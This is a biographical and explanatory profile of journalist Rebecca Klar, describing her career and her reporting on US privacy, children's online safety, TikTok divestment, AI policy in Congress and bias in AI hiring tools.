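# Rebecca Klar: Reporting on Technology Policy, AI and Workplace Law

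## Career: local news, The Hill and Bloomberg Law

Rebecca Klar is an American journalist who reports on workplace law for Bloomberg Law, a legal news and research service. She mainly covers the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Before that, she covered technology policy from October 2020 to mid-2024 for The Hill, a Washington news outlet that reports on Congress, federal agencies and elections.

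Technology policy reporters in Washington write about what government does, or tries to do, to technology companies. Much of that happens in Congress, where they read new bills, follow hearings, count supporters and ask companies and campaigners what they think of the text. A good deal also happens outside Congress. Klar (2025) linked on the social network Bluesky to her Hill stories on a Federal Trade Commission lawsuit against Amazon, Supreme Court arguments over social media laws in Texas and Florida, and new European rules for six large technology companies. Another story reported a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of adult TikTok users post 98 percent of the videos.

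### Student papers and local news

Klar graduated from Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, in May 2017. Her portfolio page lists the degree as English with a concentration in rhetoric. The trade notice *The Hill taps Klar to cover tech policy* (Ahmed, 2020) lists her student journalism as an opinion column at the Binghamton student newspaper Pipe Dream, an editing post at Harpur Perspective, and reporting for The Chautauquan Daily, the summer newspaper of the Chautauqua Institution in western New York. It also mentions internships at the websites InsideHook and CollegeFashionista, and contributions to the website Elite Daily.

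Klar then held two local reporting jobs. At Blank Slate Media, which publishes community news in Nassau County on Long Island, she covered politics, crime and education. At The York Dispatch, a daily paper in York, Pennsylvania, she was the city reporter, covering city government and economic development. Neither job has a published start date, but if she took both after graduating, they fit into the about two years before she moved to Washington.

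The sources differ in small ways on this period. Ahmed calls the Pennsylvania paper "The York Dispatcher". A later notice on the same trade site, Roush (2024), *Bloomberg Law hires Klar to cover EEOC*, lists The Island Now as Klar's employer, while her portfolio lists Blank Slate Media. The Island Now was Blank Slate's news site, so these accounts largely agree. Roush also gets the EEOC's name slightly wrong. Klar's portfolio is more reliable for her employers, and the notices are more useful for dates.

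### The Hill, 2019 to 2024

Klar joined The Hill in 2019 as a breaking news reporter, according to Roush. Ahmed reported her move to the technology team on 7 October 2020. By the time she left, she had covered artificial intelligence, data privacy, antitrust law and online disinformation, according to Roush.

Klar chose the six articles on her portfolio page, and most are longer pieces that use a news event to examine a broader issue. One covered the rapper Ye's planned purchase of the social media app Parler as part of a run of billionaires buying or building platforms. Another began with the attack at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's home and went on to discuss research on the online abuse of women who run for office. A third reported that traffickers were approaching Ukrainian refugees in the online groups where the refugees were looking for help, sometimes by posing as volunteers. These stories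 belong to the technology policy beat, even though none is about a bill, because lawmakers cite such problems when they propose to regulate platforms.

Klar also co-wrote The Hill's Technology email newsletter, which opened with a lead item headed "The Big Story". The media database Prowly's *Rebecca Klar* reproduces the openings of several issues from her last weeks there. One led on the trouble AI's electricity use was causing for technology companies' climate goals, and two led on children's safety bills in the Senate. The newsletter continued after she left. The staff biography *Miranda Nazzaro* describes a similar route, with Nazzaro starting on breaking news at The Hill in 2023 and later co-writing the newsletter.

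### How a bill moves through Congress

Much of Klar's work at The Hill was reporting on how far bills had progressed through Congress. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles the subject, which for many technology bills in the House is the Energy and Commerce Committee. Most bills get no further. If the committee's chair wants to take one up, the committee usually holds a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The two can be weeks or months apart, but they fell on the same day for the House bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok or face a ban. Klar posted that the committee was holding its hearing ahead of an afternoon markup.

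The chambers then follow different procedures. In the House, the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor, and a simple majority can pass them. A faster procedure, meant for bills with wide support, limits debate and requires two thirds of those voting.

Senate debate has no automatic end, so opponents can filibuster a bill by refusing to let debate finish. Senators can end debate with a vote called cloture, which usually needs 60 of the 100 senators. This is why reporters count co-sponsors, the members who formally put their names to someone else's bill. When the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill requiring online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors, reached 62 co-sponsors, Klar told her followers that it now had a path past the filibuster. The majority leader still had to give the bill time on the floor before the Senate voted for cloture,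 86 to 1, in July 2024.

After cloture, the Senate votes on the bill itself, which needs only a simple majority to pass. The bill then goes to the other chamber, which may send it through its own committee, change it or ignore it. Both chambers have to pass identical text before the president can sign or veto it, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill that is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends expires, even if one chamber passed it by a large margin, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

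### Bloomberg Law, from 2024

Roush reported on 29 July 2024 that Bloomberg Law had hired Klar to cover the EEOC and workplace issues. She had not quite finished at The Hill, since Prowly's list of her articles includes a report on the Senate's 30 July vote to pass KOSA and a companion privacy bill.

In her new job, Klar followed an agency more than a legislature. The EEOC investigates complaints against employers and takes some of them to court. Its commissioners serve staggered terms, so an election does not immediately change its direction. In November 2024, Klar reported that Donald Trump's second administration wanted to move the agency away from diversity programmes but would face a Democratic majority on the commission until 2026. In January 2025, she reported that Trump had chosen Andrea Lucas, a Republican commissioner, as acting chair.

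Most EEOC investigations begin when a worker files a charge, a formal complaint of discrimination. An individual commissioner can also file one confidentially, and outsiders learn of it only if the matter reaches court or the employer makes it public. In a representative *Punching In* column of 1 December 2025, Klar (2025) used recent court filings and settlements to describe how Lucas had used this power. One filing was a request for a court to enforce a subpoena against the University of Pennsylvania in an antisemitism investigation that Lucas had started, one of at least three such investigations of US colleges.

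Klar compared those cases with the agency's own figures. Commissioners filed about 13 such charges a year in the five years before Lucas joined, and nearly 21 a year from 2020 to 2024, when Lucas filed more than any colleague. The charges led to only eight lawsuits between fiscal years 2015 and 2024. Klar also pointed out that such charges are most useful to a commissioner in the minority, as Lucas was under President Biden, and that with a Republican majority she might now need them less.

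Klar also based stories on internal government documents. In March 2025 she reported on an email from regional directors of the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which polices discrimination by federal contractors. The directors pressed their acting director to meet with staff about a plan to lay off 90 percent of them. She also continued to write about technology, including an August 2025 story on AI hiring tools and autistic job applicants.

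Klar was still writing for Bloomberg Law in the spring of 2026. The National Women's Law Center's *EEO 1 Fact Sheet July 2026* (2026) cites her 15 May article on an EEOC plan to stop collecting employers' data on the race and sex of their workers. Her portfolio page is out of date and still describes her as a tech reporter at The Hill. Its biography is older than the articles beneath it, since nearly the same words appear in the notes to *Rebecca Klar, Tech Reporter at The Hill* (2021), a podcast interview from April of that year.

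There is no record that Klar worked at Politico. Neither trade notice mentions it, nor does the list of former employers on her Bluesky profile, which goes back to Pipe Dream. Rebecca Kern, who did cover technology policy for Politico, is a different journalist. When Kern briefed National Press Foundation fellows in November 2022, the foundation described her as covering online speech, misinformation, content moderation and technology policy on Capitol Hill. Kern has a journalism degree from American University and came to Politico from Bloomberg Government, a sister service of Bloomberg Law. Tech Policy Press' *Rebecca Kern* also lists a short period in public affairs at the Federal Trade Commission. Both names can appear on Bloomberg Government's site because it also carries Klar's *Punching In* column.

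### Bylines as evidence

Most of what an outsider can learn about a news reporter's work comes from bylines and the lists that collect them, which vary in quality. The Hill lists publication times to the minute, so Klar's story on a judge's refusal of copyright for AI art can be dated with certainty to 2:06 pm on 21 August 2023. Prowly copies the openings of articles but omits the dates. Klar's Bluesky posts have dates, but ten of them share a single minute on 20 November 2024, and one of the ten announces the lawsuit against Amazon, which the government had filed more than a year earlier, in September 2023. Klar probably imported the older posts in one batch, so their dates are not reliable evidence of when the events happened.

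Counting entries can overstate how much Klar reported. Prowly's list has five items on the two children's bills from about a week in July 2024, but two are newsletters that open with much the same words as the articles, so the five entries represent perhaps three pieces of reporting. They appeared so close together because of the Senate's timetable.

A byline record is good evidence of what a reporter covered and when, if dates and duplicates are checked carefully. The full text of an article also shows whom the reporter quoted, but second-hand accounts of it can mislead. Equal Rights Advocates' *Bloomberg Law* (2026), a post about the May 2026 article on employer data, includes a comment the group's own policy director, Jessica Ramey Stender, made to Bloomberg Law that the plan would make discrimination harder to identify. The National Women's Law Center, which cites the same article, also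 opposes the plan. A reader who knew the article only through these two groups would see only criticism of the plan, regardless of whom else Klar had quoted.

Klar's articles are poor evidence of what she thinks. Quoted opinions, even colourful ones, belong to the people quoted. The headline of her profile of Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer for victims of online abuse, includes the word "pervs" because Goldberg uses it. Editors also shape the articles, and *Punching In* names two of them. Two reporters sign separate parts of that column, so a database that listed all of it under Klar would credit her with Parker Purifoy's item on the Labor Department.

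Klar's news writing includes judgements. She called the EEOC's eight lawsuits "a mere eight" and wrote that Lucas used commissioner charges to advance an agenda. These are interpretations of evidence that readers can check against the figures and filings in the same column, and they don't show whether Klar approves of the agenda. Pipe Dream says its opinion pages carry the views of the columnists, so any column Klar wrote there would be direct evidence of her views as an undergraduate, at least three years before she began covering technology policy.

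## Reporting on privacy, children's safety and TikTok bills

At The Hill, Klar covered three long fights in Congress, over a national privacy law, children's safety online and the Chinese ownership of TikTok. Her authorship is clear for most of the coverage described here. She signed the newsletter on the Senate's passage of KOSA, lists an early TikTok article on her portfolio page, and posted the February 2024 KOSA story and the March 2024 TikTok story on Bluesky as her own coverage. But The Hill's mirror site omits bylines, including those for its reports on the 2022 privacy vote and the KOSA cloture vote, so it is safest to credit those two to The Hill.

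### A national privacy law

In 2022 the US had no general law on what companies could do with personal data, and some states had begun to write their own. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) was a House bill to set a single national standard. It would have required companies to limit the data they collected, take special care with sensitive data and stop targeting advertisements by tracking people across websites, according to *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Advances in Congress* (2022), a notice from EPIC, a privacy group that supported the bill.

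On 20 July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 to send ADPPA to the full House. The privacy professionals' association IAPP noted in *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor* that no comprehensive privacy bill had got that far in either chamber before.

About half of The Hill's *House panel advances landmark federal data privacy bill* covers California's objections to the bill, ADPPA. The two votes against it came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Diaz Barragán. California had the strongest privacy law in the country, and ADPPA would have preempted, or overridden, much of it. Eshoo told the committee that the bill would be an improvement for much of the country but not for Californians. She proposed an amendment to make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

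Frank Pallone, the committee's Democratic chair, opposed the amendment because it would undo the deal behind the bill. Roughly, Republicans would get a single national rule, which they wanted because varying state rules burden small firms. Democrats would get a private right of action, letting individuals sue companies that broke the law. The amendment failed.

The bill's sponsors had already made concessions. They gave California's privacy agency the power to enforce the federal law and cut the wait for private lawsuits from four years after the law took effect to two. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had criticized the four-year wait. The Hill reported that the bill still had little chance in the Senate without her support, even though Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, backed it.

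The bill also had less support in the House than the 53 votes suggested. Doris Matsui, another California Democrat, voted yes to keep the discussion going and said she would oppose the bill on the floor unless it changed. The Hill was right to give the obstacles so much space. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, raised the same objection that September. The House never voted on ADPPA, and it expired in January 2023.

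Cantwell and the committee's next chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, agreed on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, in April 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Advance Data Privacy Bill That Brings Mixed Reviews* (2024) reports that a House subcommittee approved a draft unanimously that May. By then its sponsors had added large parts of a children's privacy bill. Two analysts at the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, suggested in CyberScoop's *Federal privacy bill passes House subcommittee* that the sponsors did this to win more votes. The full committee never voted on the bill, and it expired too.

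### Children's safety and the duty of care

That children's privacy bill was COPPA 2.0, the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. It would update a 1998 law, which protects the data of children under 13, to cover teenagers up to 16 and ban advertising targeted at minors. KOSA deals with how platforms work, and its most disputed part is a "duty of care".

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. The Senate's current text would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and suicidal behaviour, whenever they design and introduce a feature. Typical features include endless scrolling and automatic recommendations. A regulator could sue a company over how it built its recommendation system, even if every post on the platform was lawful.

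Critics thought this would lead platforms to suppress lawful speech. For example, a recommendation system might show a depressed 14-year-old one post after another about self-harm. The harm would come partly from the repetition and partly from the posts' content. A company worried about being sued over posts it left up could redesign the system, but it would be cheaper to hide the whole subject from teenagers, including lawful posts by people who had recovered.

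Early versions of KOSA let state attorneys general, many of them elected partisans, enforce the duty. LGBTQ groups worried that an attorney general could argue that posts about being transgender made children anxious or depressed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had openly said it wanted to use bills like KOSA to restrict transgender content, according to The 19th's *Why some LGBTQ groups oppose the current Kids Online Safety Act* (2024).

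KOSA's lead sponsors, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn, revised the bill in February 2024. They tied the duty of care more closely to design features that keep children hooked, and left enforcement of that duty to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Seven LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, then dropped their opposition. The Washington Blade's *LGBTQ groups drop opposition to Kids Online Safety Act* quotes their letter to Blumenthal's office, in which they thanked the senator for addressing "potential adverse consequences for LGBTQ+ youth".

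Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer endorsed the new version on 15 February, and 14 more senators signed on, bringing the total to the 62 that Klar highlighted. Schumer's support mattered as much as the number because the bill still needed floor time. Klar's story was headlined "Schumer, LGBTQ+ advocates back updated kids online safety bill". "Back" was a strong word for the advocacy groups, since they had only dropped their opposition. Brookings' *Children's online safety laws are failing LGBTQ youth* later described GLAAD's position at this stage as neutral.

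Other groups still objected. On 23 July 2024, as Schumer prepared to call the vote, the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2024) called KOSA "dangerous and misguided" and said dozens of LGBTQ, civil liberties and human rights groups opposed it.

### The Senate votes of July 2024

The Senate voted 86 to 1 for cloture on 25 July. The Hill quoted two opponents. Rand Paul, the Republican who cast the only vote against, called the bill "Pandora's box for censorship" because people could argue that almost any content contributed to some mental disorder. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, was more concerned about who would enforce it, and feared that a future Trump-aligned administration could press companies to censor information about LGBTQ issues and reproductive health. He called the February changes constructive but insufficient, and planned to vote against the bill itself.

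On 30 July the Senate passed KOSA and COPPA 2.0 as one package, 91 to 3, with Republican Mike Lee joining Paul and Wyden in voting against it. Axios' *Senate easily passes kids online safety package* (2024) called it the most substantial technology regulation to pass the Senate in years. Klar's move to Bloomberg Law had become public the day before, but she and Julia Shapero still led The Hill's newsletter with the vote.

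That issue, The Hill's *Kids' online safety bills easily pass in Senate*, quotes two supporters by name. President Biden urged the House to send the package on without delay and said the growing use of AI made it more important. Blumenthal told the Senate, "At its core this bill is a product design bill," and compared it to rules requiring seat belts in cars and choking warnings on toys. The newsletter names the three senators who voted no but doesn't quote them; their reasons appear in the earlier cloture report. It gives the censorship objection one sentence near the end, attributed to industry and advocacy groups.

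Blumenthal's comparison works well for endless scrolling, which can keep a child awake whatever is on the screen, but less well for recommendations. Klar and Shapero described the duty as covering harm "such as that caused by content promoting self-harm", and a recommendation system can reduce that harm only by treating some content differently.

The courts may have to draw this line feature by feature. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains in *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) that courts have found some limits on design do not restrict speech, which makes them easy to defend. A limit that applies only to speech with certain content can face strict scrutiny, a constitutional test that few laws survive. KOSA's sponsors therefore have a good defense for regulating some features and a much weaker one for others.

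### KOSA and COPPA 2.0 after 2024

The package stalled in the House and expired in January 2025. Senators then reintroduced both bills. According to Brookings, GLAAD went back to opposing KOSA because the FTC had new leadership. The 2024 revision had reassured the group by having the FTC, not state attorneys general, enforce the duty of care, but that only helped while the group trusted the FTC. Wyden had made much the same point before the vote.

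The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026, as the office of its sponsor, Senator Edward J. Markey, announced in *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage* (2026). On 29 June the House voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a package that included versions of COPPA 2.0 and KOSA but dropped KOSA's duty of care.

The House text would instead require platforms to keep "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale of products such as drugs and alcohol, and financial deception. The Senate's list also includes eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and depression and anxiety linked to compulsive use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). These extra harms are the most open to the censorship objection, because it is hard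 to say which posts contribute to a teenager's depression, but they are also the harms many of the bill's supporters most want to prevent. The Senate version covers more services as well, including video games and messaging apps, while the House version gives parents more control over direct messages.

Both texts say they do not require platforms to verify users' ages. But the House version would apply when a company "should have known" that a user was a minor, and the Senate's standard also goes beyond what a company actually knows. Some companies might check every user's age, including adults', to be safe.

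Lawmakers again disagreed about preemption, this time over the KIDS Act. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that Cantwell said the House language would have blocked landmark cases against social media companies in California. Pallone replied that states could still pass and enforce stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. The Congressional Research Service largely supports Pallone's reading. It describes the bill as a federal floor that would override only conflicting state laws and would preserve state product liability law, though courts would still have to decide what counts as a conflict. Eshoo had asked for a federal floor in 2022, when Pallone argued against it.

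The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA, with its duty of care, on 5 August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). When the Congressional Research Service updated its account on 24 August, the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote, and the House and Senate had not agreed on a common text. Blackburn had also been working with the White House on a deal to pair children's safety rules with a federal override of some state AI laws, but Cantwell opposed linking the two.

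### Forcing the sale of TikTok

In early 2023, more than a year before the TikTok bill became law, Klar reported that the app faced pressure from both parties in Congress. Some members wanted to ban it, and others were asking the main app stores to drop it. Klar wrote in the article, which she chose for her portfolio, that lawmakers were mostly worried about the data TikTok could collect on what people did on their devices, inside and outside the app. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and Chinese law can compel companies to help the country's intelligence services. Some lawmakers also feared that the Chinese government could influence which videos Americans saw.

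The first TikTok bills failed. Democrats said a Republican bill to ban the app was rushed and might restrict free speech. A bipartisan Senate bill would have let the Commerce Department identify and potentially ban risky apps, but it lost momentum despite White House support.

On 5 March 2024, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House committee on China, introduced a bill designed to avoid these problems. It would give ByteDance about six months to sell TikTok. If ByteDance refused, app stores and web hosting companies could no longer distribute the app in the US. The president could also apply the law to other apps controlled from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

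Klar's story on the bill, The Hill's *House bill would force ByteDance to divest TikTok or face ban*, quotes a TikTok spokesperson, Alex Haurek, who called it "an outright ban" that would trample the free speech rights of 170 million Americans. It also quotes McMorris Rodgers, who praised the sponsors and promised to move quickly. The story mentions the national security concern but quotes nobody making the case in detail, and it raises the possibility that users might find ways around a ban. Semafor's *New bipartisan push aims to force sale of TikTok* includes a blunter message from the sponsors, who told TikTok to break with the Chinese Communist Party.

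The bill's sponsors said it targeted TikTok's ownership, since Americans could keep posting and watching the same videos under a new owner. TikTok said the bill was a ban in practice because a sale on those terms was impossible. When the Energy and Commerce Committee took up the bill two days later, Klar reported that critics of earlier bans had the same First Amendment concerns about this bill.

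The House passed the bill on 13 March by 352 to 65. Freking (2024) had reported that morning, in *TikTok bill that could lead to a U.S. ban*, that its chances in the Senate were uncertain. House leaders responded by tying a revised version to aid for Ukraine and Israel, which made it much harder for senators to block. The House approved the measure containing the new version on 20 April by 360 to 58. The revised version gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, with a possible extension, according to JURIST's *US House passes bill forcing ByteDance to divest from TikTok* (2024). The Senate passed the package within days, and Biden signed it on 24 April, seven weeks after Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced their bill.

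TikTok sued, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed that the law affected speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important government interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. They held that keeping Americans' data from China was such an interest. TikTok's data collection, which Klar had described in early 2023, was enough to justify the law, and the justices did not base their decision on the fear that China would manipulate the videos.

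President Trump then postponed enforcement several times. In January 2026 a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners, including the software company Oracle, took over TikTok's US operations, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

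## Reporting on AI in Congress and in hiring

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Congress spent much of the next two years learning about AI. It held fewer important votes on AI than on TikTok or children's safety, so Klar's AI coverage relies more on what experts, companies and senators thought the risks were.

### The AI race in early 2023

"The AI arms race is on. Are regulators ready?" appeared in mid-February 2023, a week after Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft announced an AI version of its search engine, Bing. The Oregon television station KOIN (2023) carried the article unsigned, but Klar lists it on her portfolio page with the same opening, so her authorship is clear.

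Klar began by describing how generative AI, which produces text or images on request, could spread misinformation, give biased results and increase the collection of Americans' personal data. She gave the most space to misinformation. In Google's demonstration of Bard, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, though a different telescope had captured one in 2004.

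Nathalie Maréchal of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Klar that users often wouldn't notice such an error unless they were experts or checked it themselves. Rayid Ghani, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that putting chatbots into search would make this worse, because users would no longer see where an answer came from. Klar added that Microsoft and Google seemed to be planning ways to show their sources, which ChatGPT did not do at the time. Maréchal also worried that people would use the tools to produce convincing disinformation cheaply.

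Bias gets much less attention. Klar gives no example of a biased result, and discrimination comes up only when Maréchal lists the harms that ADPPA, the failed privacy bill, would have addressed.

Maréchal argued that a privacy law would still help after companies had trained their systems on old personal data, because data on recent behaviour is the most valuable to them. This argument is convincing for advertising, her example, but less so for chatbots, because a model can sometimes repeat an address or medical detail from its training data, and old details can still do harm.

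Federal guidance was mostly voluntary. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Ghani said regulators had not worked out whether to regulate how companies build AI or what it produces. Microsoft executives cautioned against rules that would slow the industry, warning that Chinese competitors might not slow down too. Maréchal called the point about China a "nonsense argument". Klar quoted the two outside experts at length and mostly paraphrased the companies, so the critics come across more vividly.

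President Biden went beyond voluntary guidance in October 2023 by ordering developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### The first AI Insight Forum

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced in June 2023 that he would hold AI Insight Forums, closed-door meetings where experts would brief senators. On 28 August, The Hill's *Musk, tech CEOs to attend Schumer’s AI Senate forum* (2023) gave the guest list for the first forum, crediting Axios (2023) with the news. The list included Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Guests from worker, civil rights, advocacy and creative groups would also attend, but The Hill named only the executives.

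The surviving copy of that report has no byline, but Klar's name is on the newsletter that previewed the meeting. Klar (2023) wrote in *Senate to take on AI rules* that two Senate committees would hold public hearings on AI the day before the forum, with Microsoft's president among the witnesses.

More than 60 senators came to hear a panel of 22 people on 13 September, according to The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023). Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room raised a hand when asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI. This agreement was weaker than it sounds, because supporters of a licensing system and supporters of a few voluntary standards could both have raised a hand. The Hill reported that the participants reached no clear consensus on what the rules should be or which agency should enforce them. Jalonick and O'Brien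 (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, similarly wrote that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation.

Klar probably wrote The Hill's report on the meeting. Among Bluesky posts promoting her own work, she linked to a Hill story about it but did not say who wrote it. The copy on The Hill's mirror site names only Mychael Schnell, as a contributor.

The format had critics before the meeting began, and Fortune (2023) reported a backlash over the guest list and the closed doors. Republican Senator Josh Hawley objected to treating advice from "the biggest monopolists in the world" as a breakthrough. Democrat Elizabeth Warren asked why the press could not attend and complained that senators were sitting there without asking questions. Fortune (2023) also reported Schumer's defense that senators needed to hear from experts on a highly technical subject.

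A participant in the forums later gave Fortune (2023) another argument for closed doors, saying that without cameras, the senators who came were there to learn and nobody was trying to produce a partisan moment for television. That is a real advantage over many hearings, but voters couldn't check what the executives had told the people who might regulate them. The public hearings that week made up for some of this, though they covered only the witnesses who appeared at them.

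The Hill's report on the day leaves these complaints out. It says senators "universally" found the forum useful, which was too strong given Warren's criticism. It also quotes Angus King of Maine, who called the forum "Schumer University".

### What Congress did next

Schumer said after the first forum that he hoped for a proposal in months rather than years. He held nine forums, and his bipartisan working group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024. Klar and Shapero (2024), in *What's included in Schumer's AI roadmap*, described the 31-page document, which sought at least $32 billion for non-defense AI innovation, as "light on calls for specific regulations". The roadmap mostly called for enforcing existing laws and left new ones to the Senate's committees. In *Turning Vision into Action*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised the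 senators' grasp of the issues but argued that the riskiest systems urgently needed regulation.

Hours after the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved two bills on AI in elections, with Democrats in favour and most Republicans opposed. One would have banned deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Hawley and another Republican, Susan Collins, had helped introduce that proposal the day before the first forum, but Republican leader Mitch McConnell now opposed it. Neither bill became law.

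Congress still has not passed a general law on AI, but it has passed narrower ones, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. For the most powerful models, the government has relied on voluntary agreements and existing powers. The Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026 and then lifted them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A June executive order set up a voluntary programme for reviewing the most powerful models before release, though CNN's Hadas Gold found that AI companies were unsure which models it covered (*‘It feels like early COVID’*).

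Members of Congress have drafted stronger rules. Shapero (2026), who still writes The Hill's newsletter, reported in June on a House discussion draft that would require larger developers to publish how they evaluate and manage "catastrophic risks" and to report certain safety incidents to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing a safety bill. In September, Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027.

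### The COPIED Act

On 11 July 2024, Democrats Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich and Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media (COPIED) Act. Prowly lists The Hill's article on the bill under Klar's name. She began by reporting that it would let artists and journalists control whether AI companies could train on their work.

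The bill depends on "content provenance information", a machine-readable record of where a piece of digital content came from and how it has changed. If a photographer publishes a picture online, the record might give the photographer's name, the date, the editing software and whether AI produced any part of the image. The photographer could store the record in the file's metadata or hide a signal, called a watermark, in the image itself. A program could then read the record to identify the picture and its creator for a viewer or an AI company's data collection software.

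NIST would help develop standards for such records. Companies offering AI systems that generate synthetic content, or digital versions of copyrighted works, would have two years to let users attach the records. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary also describes a ban on removing or altering the records, with a narrow exception for security research.

Once the photographer had marked the picture, an AI company could not train on it or use it to generate new content without her informed consent. The company would also have to follow her terms, including any payment she asked for. If it ignored them, she could sue, as could the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The bill would give owners a claim separate from copyright, where AI companies often argue that training is fair use and needs no permission.

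The photographer's control would depend on the mark, however. The bill would do little about unmarked copies already online, and someone who takes a screenshot can remove a picture's metadata without meaning to break the law. The photographer would also need evidence that the company had trained on a marked copy, which is hard to get when companies keep their training data secret. The control Klar described at the top of her article would therefore be strongest for new work by people who marked it carefully.

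In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, Cantwell said the bill would put creators "back in control of their content". Music, entertainment and journalism groups supported it, but the law firm Mintz, in *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce Bill to Address AI Deepfakes* (2024), judged it unlikely to pass in that Congress. The bill expired in January 2025, and the same three senators reintroduced it later that year. There is no sign that either chamber has voted on the new version, which will expire in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

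### AI hiring tools and autistic applicants

Bloomberg Law published "AI Hiring Tools Elevate Bias Danger for Autistic Job Applicants" in August 2025. Klar posted it on Bluesky with her own short summary and reposted praise for it. This makes her a likely author, but neither post credits her. She may have had a co-author, since *AI Hiring Tools*, a post on the advocacy blog Autism Answers Back, refers to the article's "reporters".

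That post gives the fullest public summary of the article. Some video interview software scores eye contact and tone of voice. Many autistic applicants make less eye contact or speak in a flatter tone, so they can lose points even when the job doesn't require eye contact or a particular tone. Résumé screening software can also give lower scores to applicants who list autism-related awards or memberships.

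Personality tests can cause similar problems. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed charges with the EEOC against the consulting firm Aon and an employer on behalf of an autistic applicant who had to take Aon's tests. The ACLU argued that the tests measured traits such as "positivity" and "liveliness" with no clear connection to particular jobs. Other tests ask applicants to match faces to emotions, and autistic people tend to score lower on these, according to Just Security.

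Employers often buy such tools to reduce bias, and Aon marketed its products as less discriminatory than traditional methods. A human interviewer may also dislike an applicant who avoids eye contact, but interviewers vary, while a company that uses the same software for every vacancy will repeat the same mistake each time.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts tests that screen out disabled people unless the tests are "job-related" and "consistent with business necessity". It also entitles applicants to reasonable accommodations, which they usually have to request. An applicant for an accounting job might ask for a live interview instead of a recorded one if she knew that software would score her voice. If the employer doesn't tell her, she has no reason to ask. If she is rejected, she may not know that the software played a part, which makes it hard to decide whether to file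 a charge with the EEOC.

In the article, Katharine Weber of Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, said employers need to check that their hiring platforms comply with the ADA. The post that Klar shared also welcomed the article's attention to the work of Lydia X. Z. Brown, Ariana Aboulafia and the ACLU's Olga Akselrod. Autism Answers Back praised the reporting but complained that it gave a voice to lawyers, policy experts and advocacy groups, while autistic applicants appeared only as categories. The complaint is fair about job applicants, but Brown is openly autistic, so the article did draw on an autistic person's expertise.

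There was less federal guidance on these tools by then. In May 2022 the EEOC and the Justice Department warned employers that AI screening could violate the ADA. In LAist's report on the warning, law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa called it a "great first step" but wanted more done to rein in the companies that make the tools. HireVue, one of the best-known of those companies, welcomed the effort and cited its own research on how autistic applicants performed. The EEOC took its AI guidance down in January 2025. The ADA did not change, so applicants can still sue, but employers lost an official explanation of how to comply.

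States have since added their own rules. Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, employers may need to offer accommodations when they use automated tools to assess applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. This solves part of the disclosure problem, but an autistic applicant may still not learn from a general notice that the software scores eye contact. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, so state protections may not last either.

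### The AI harms in Klar's coverage

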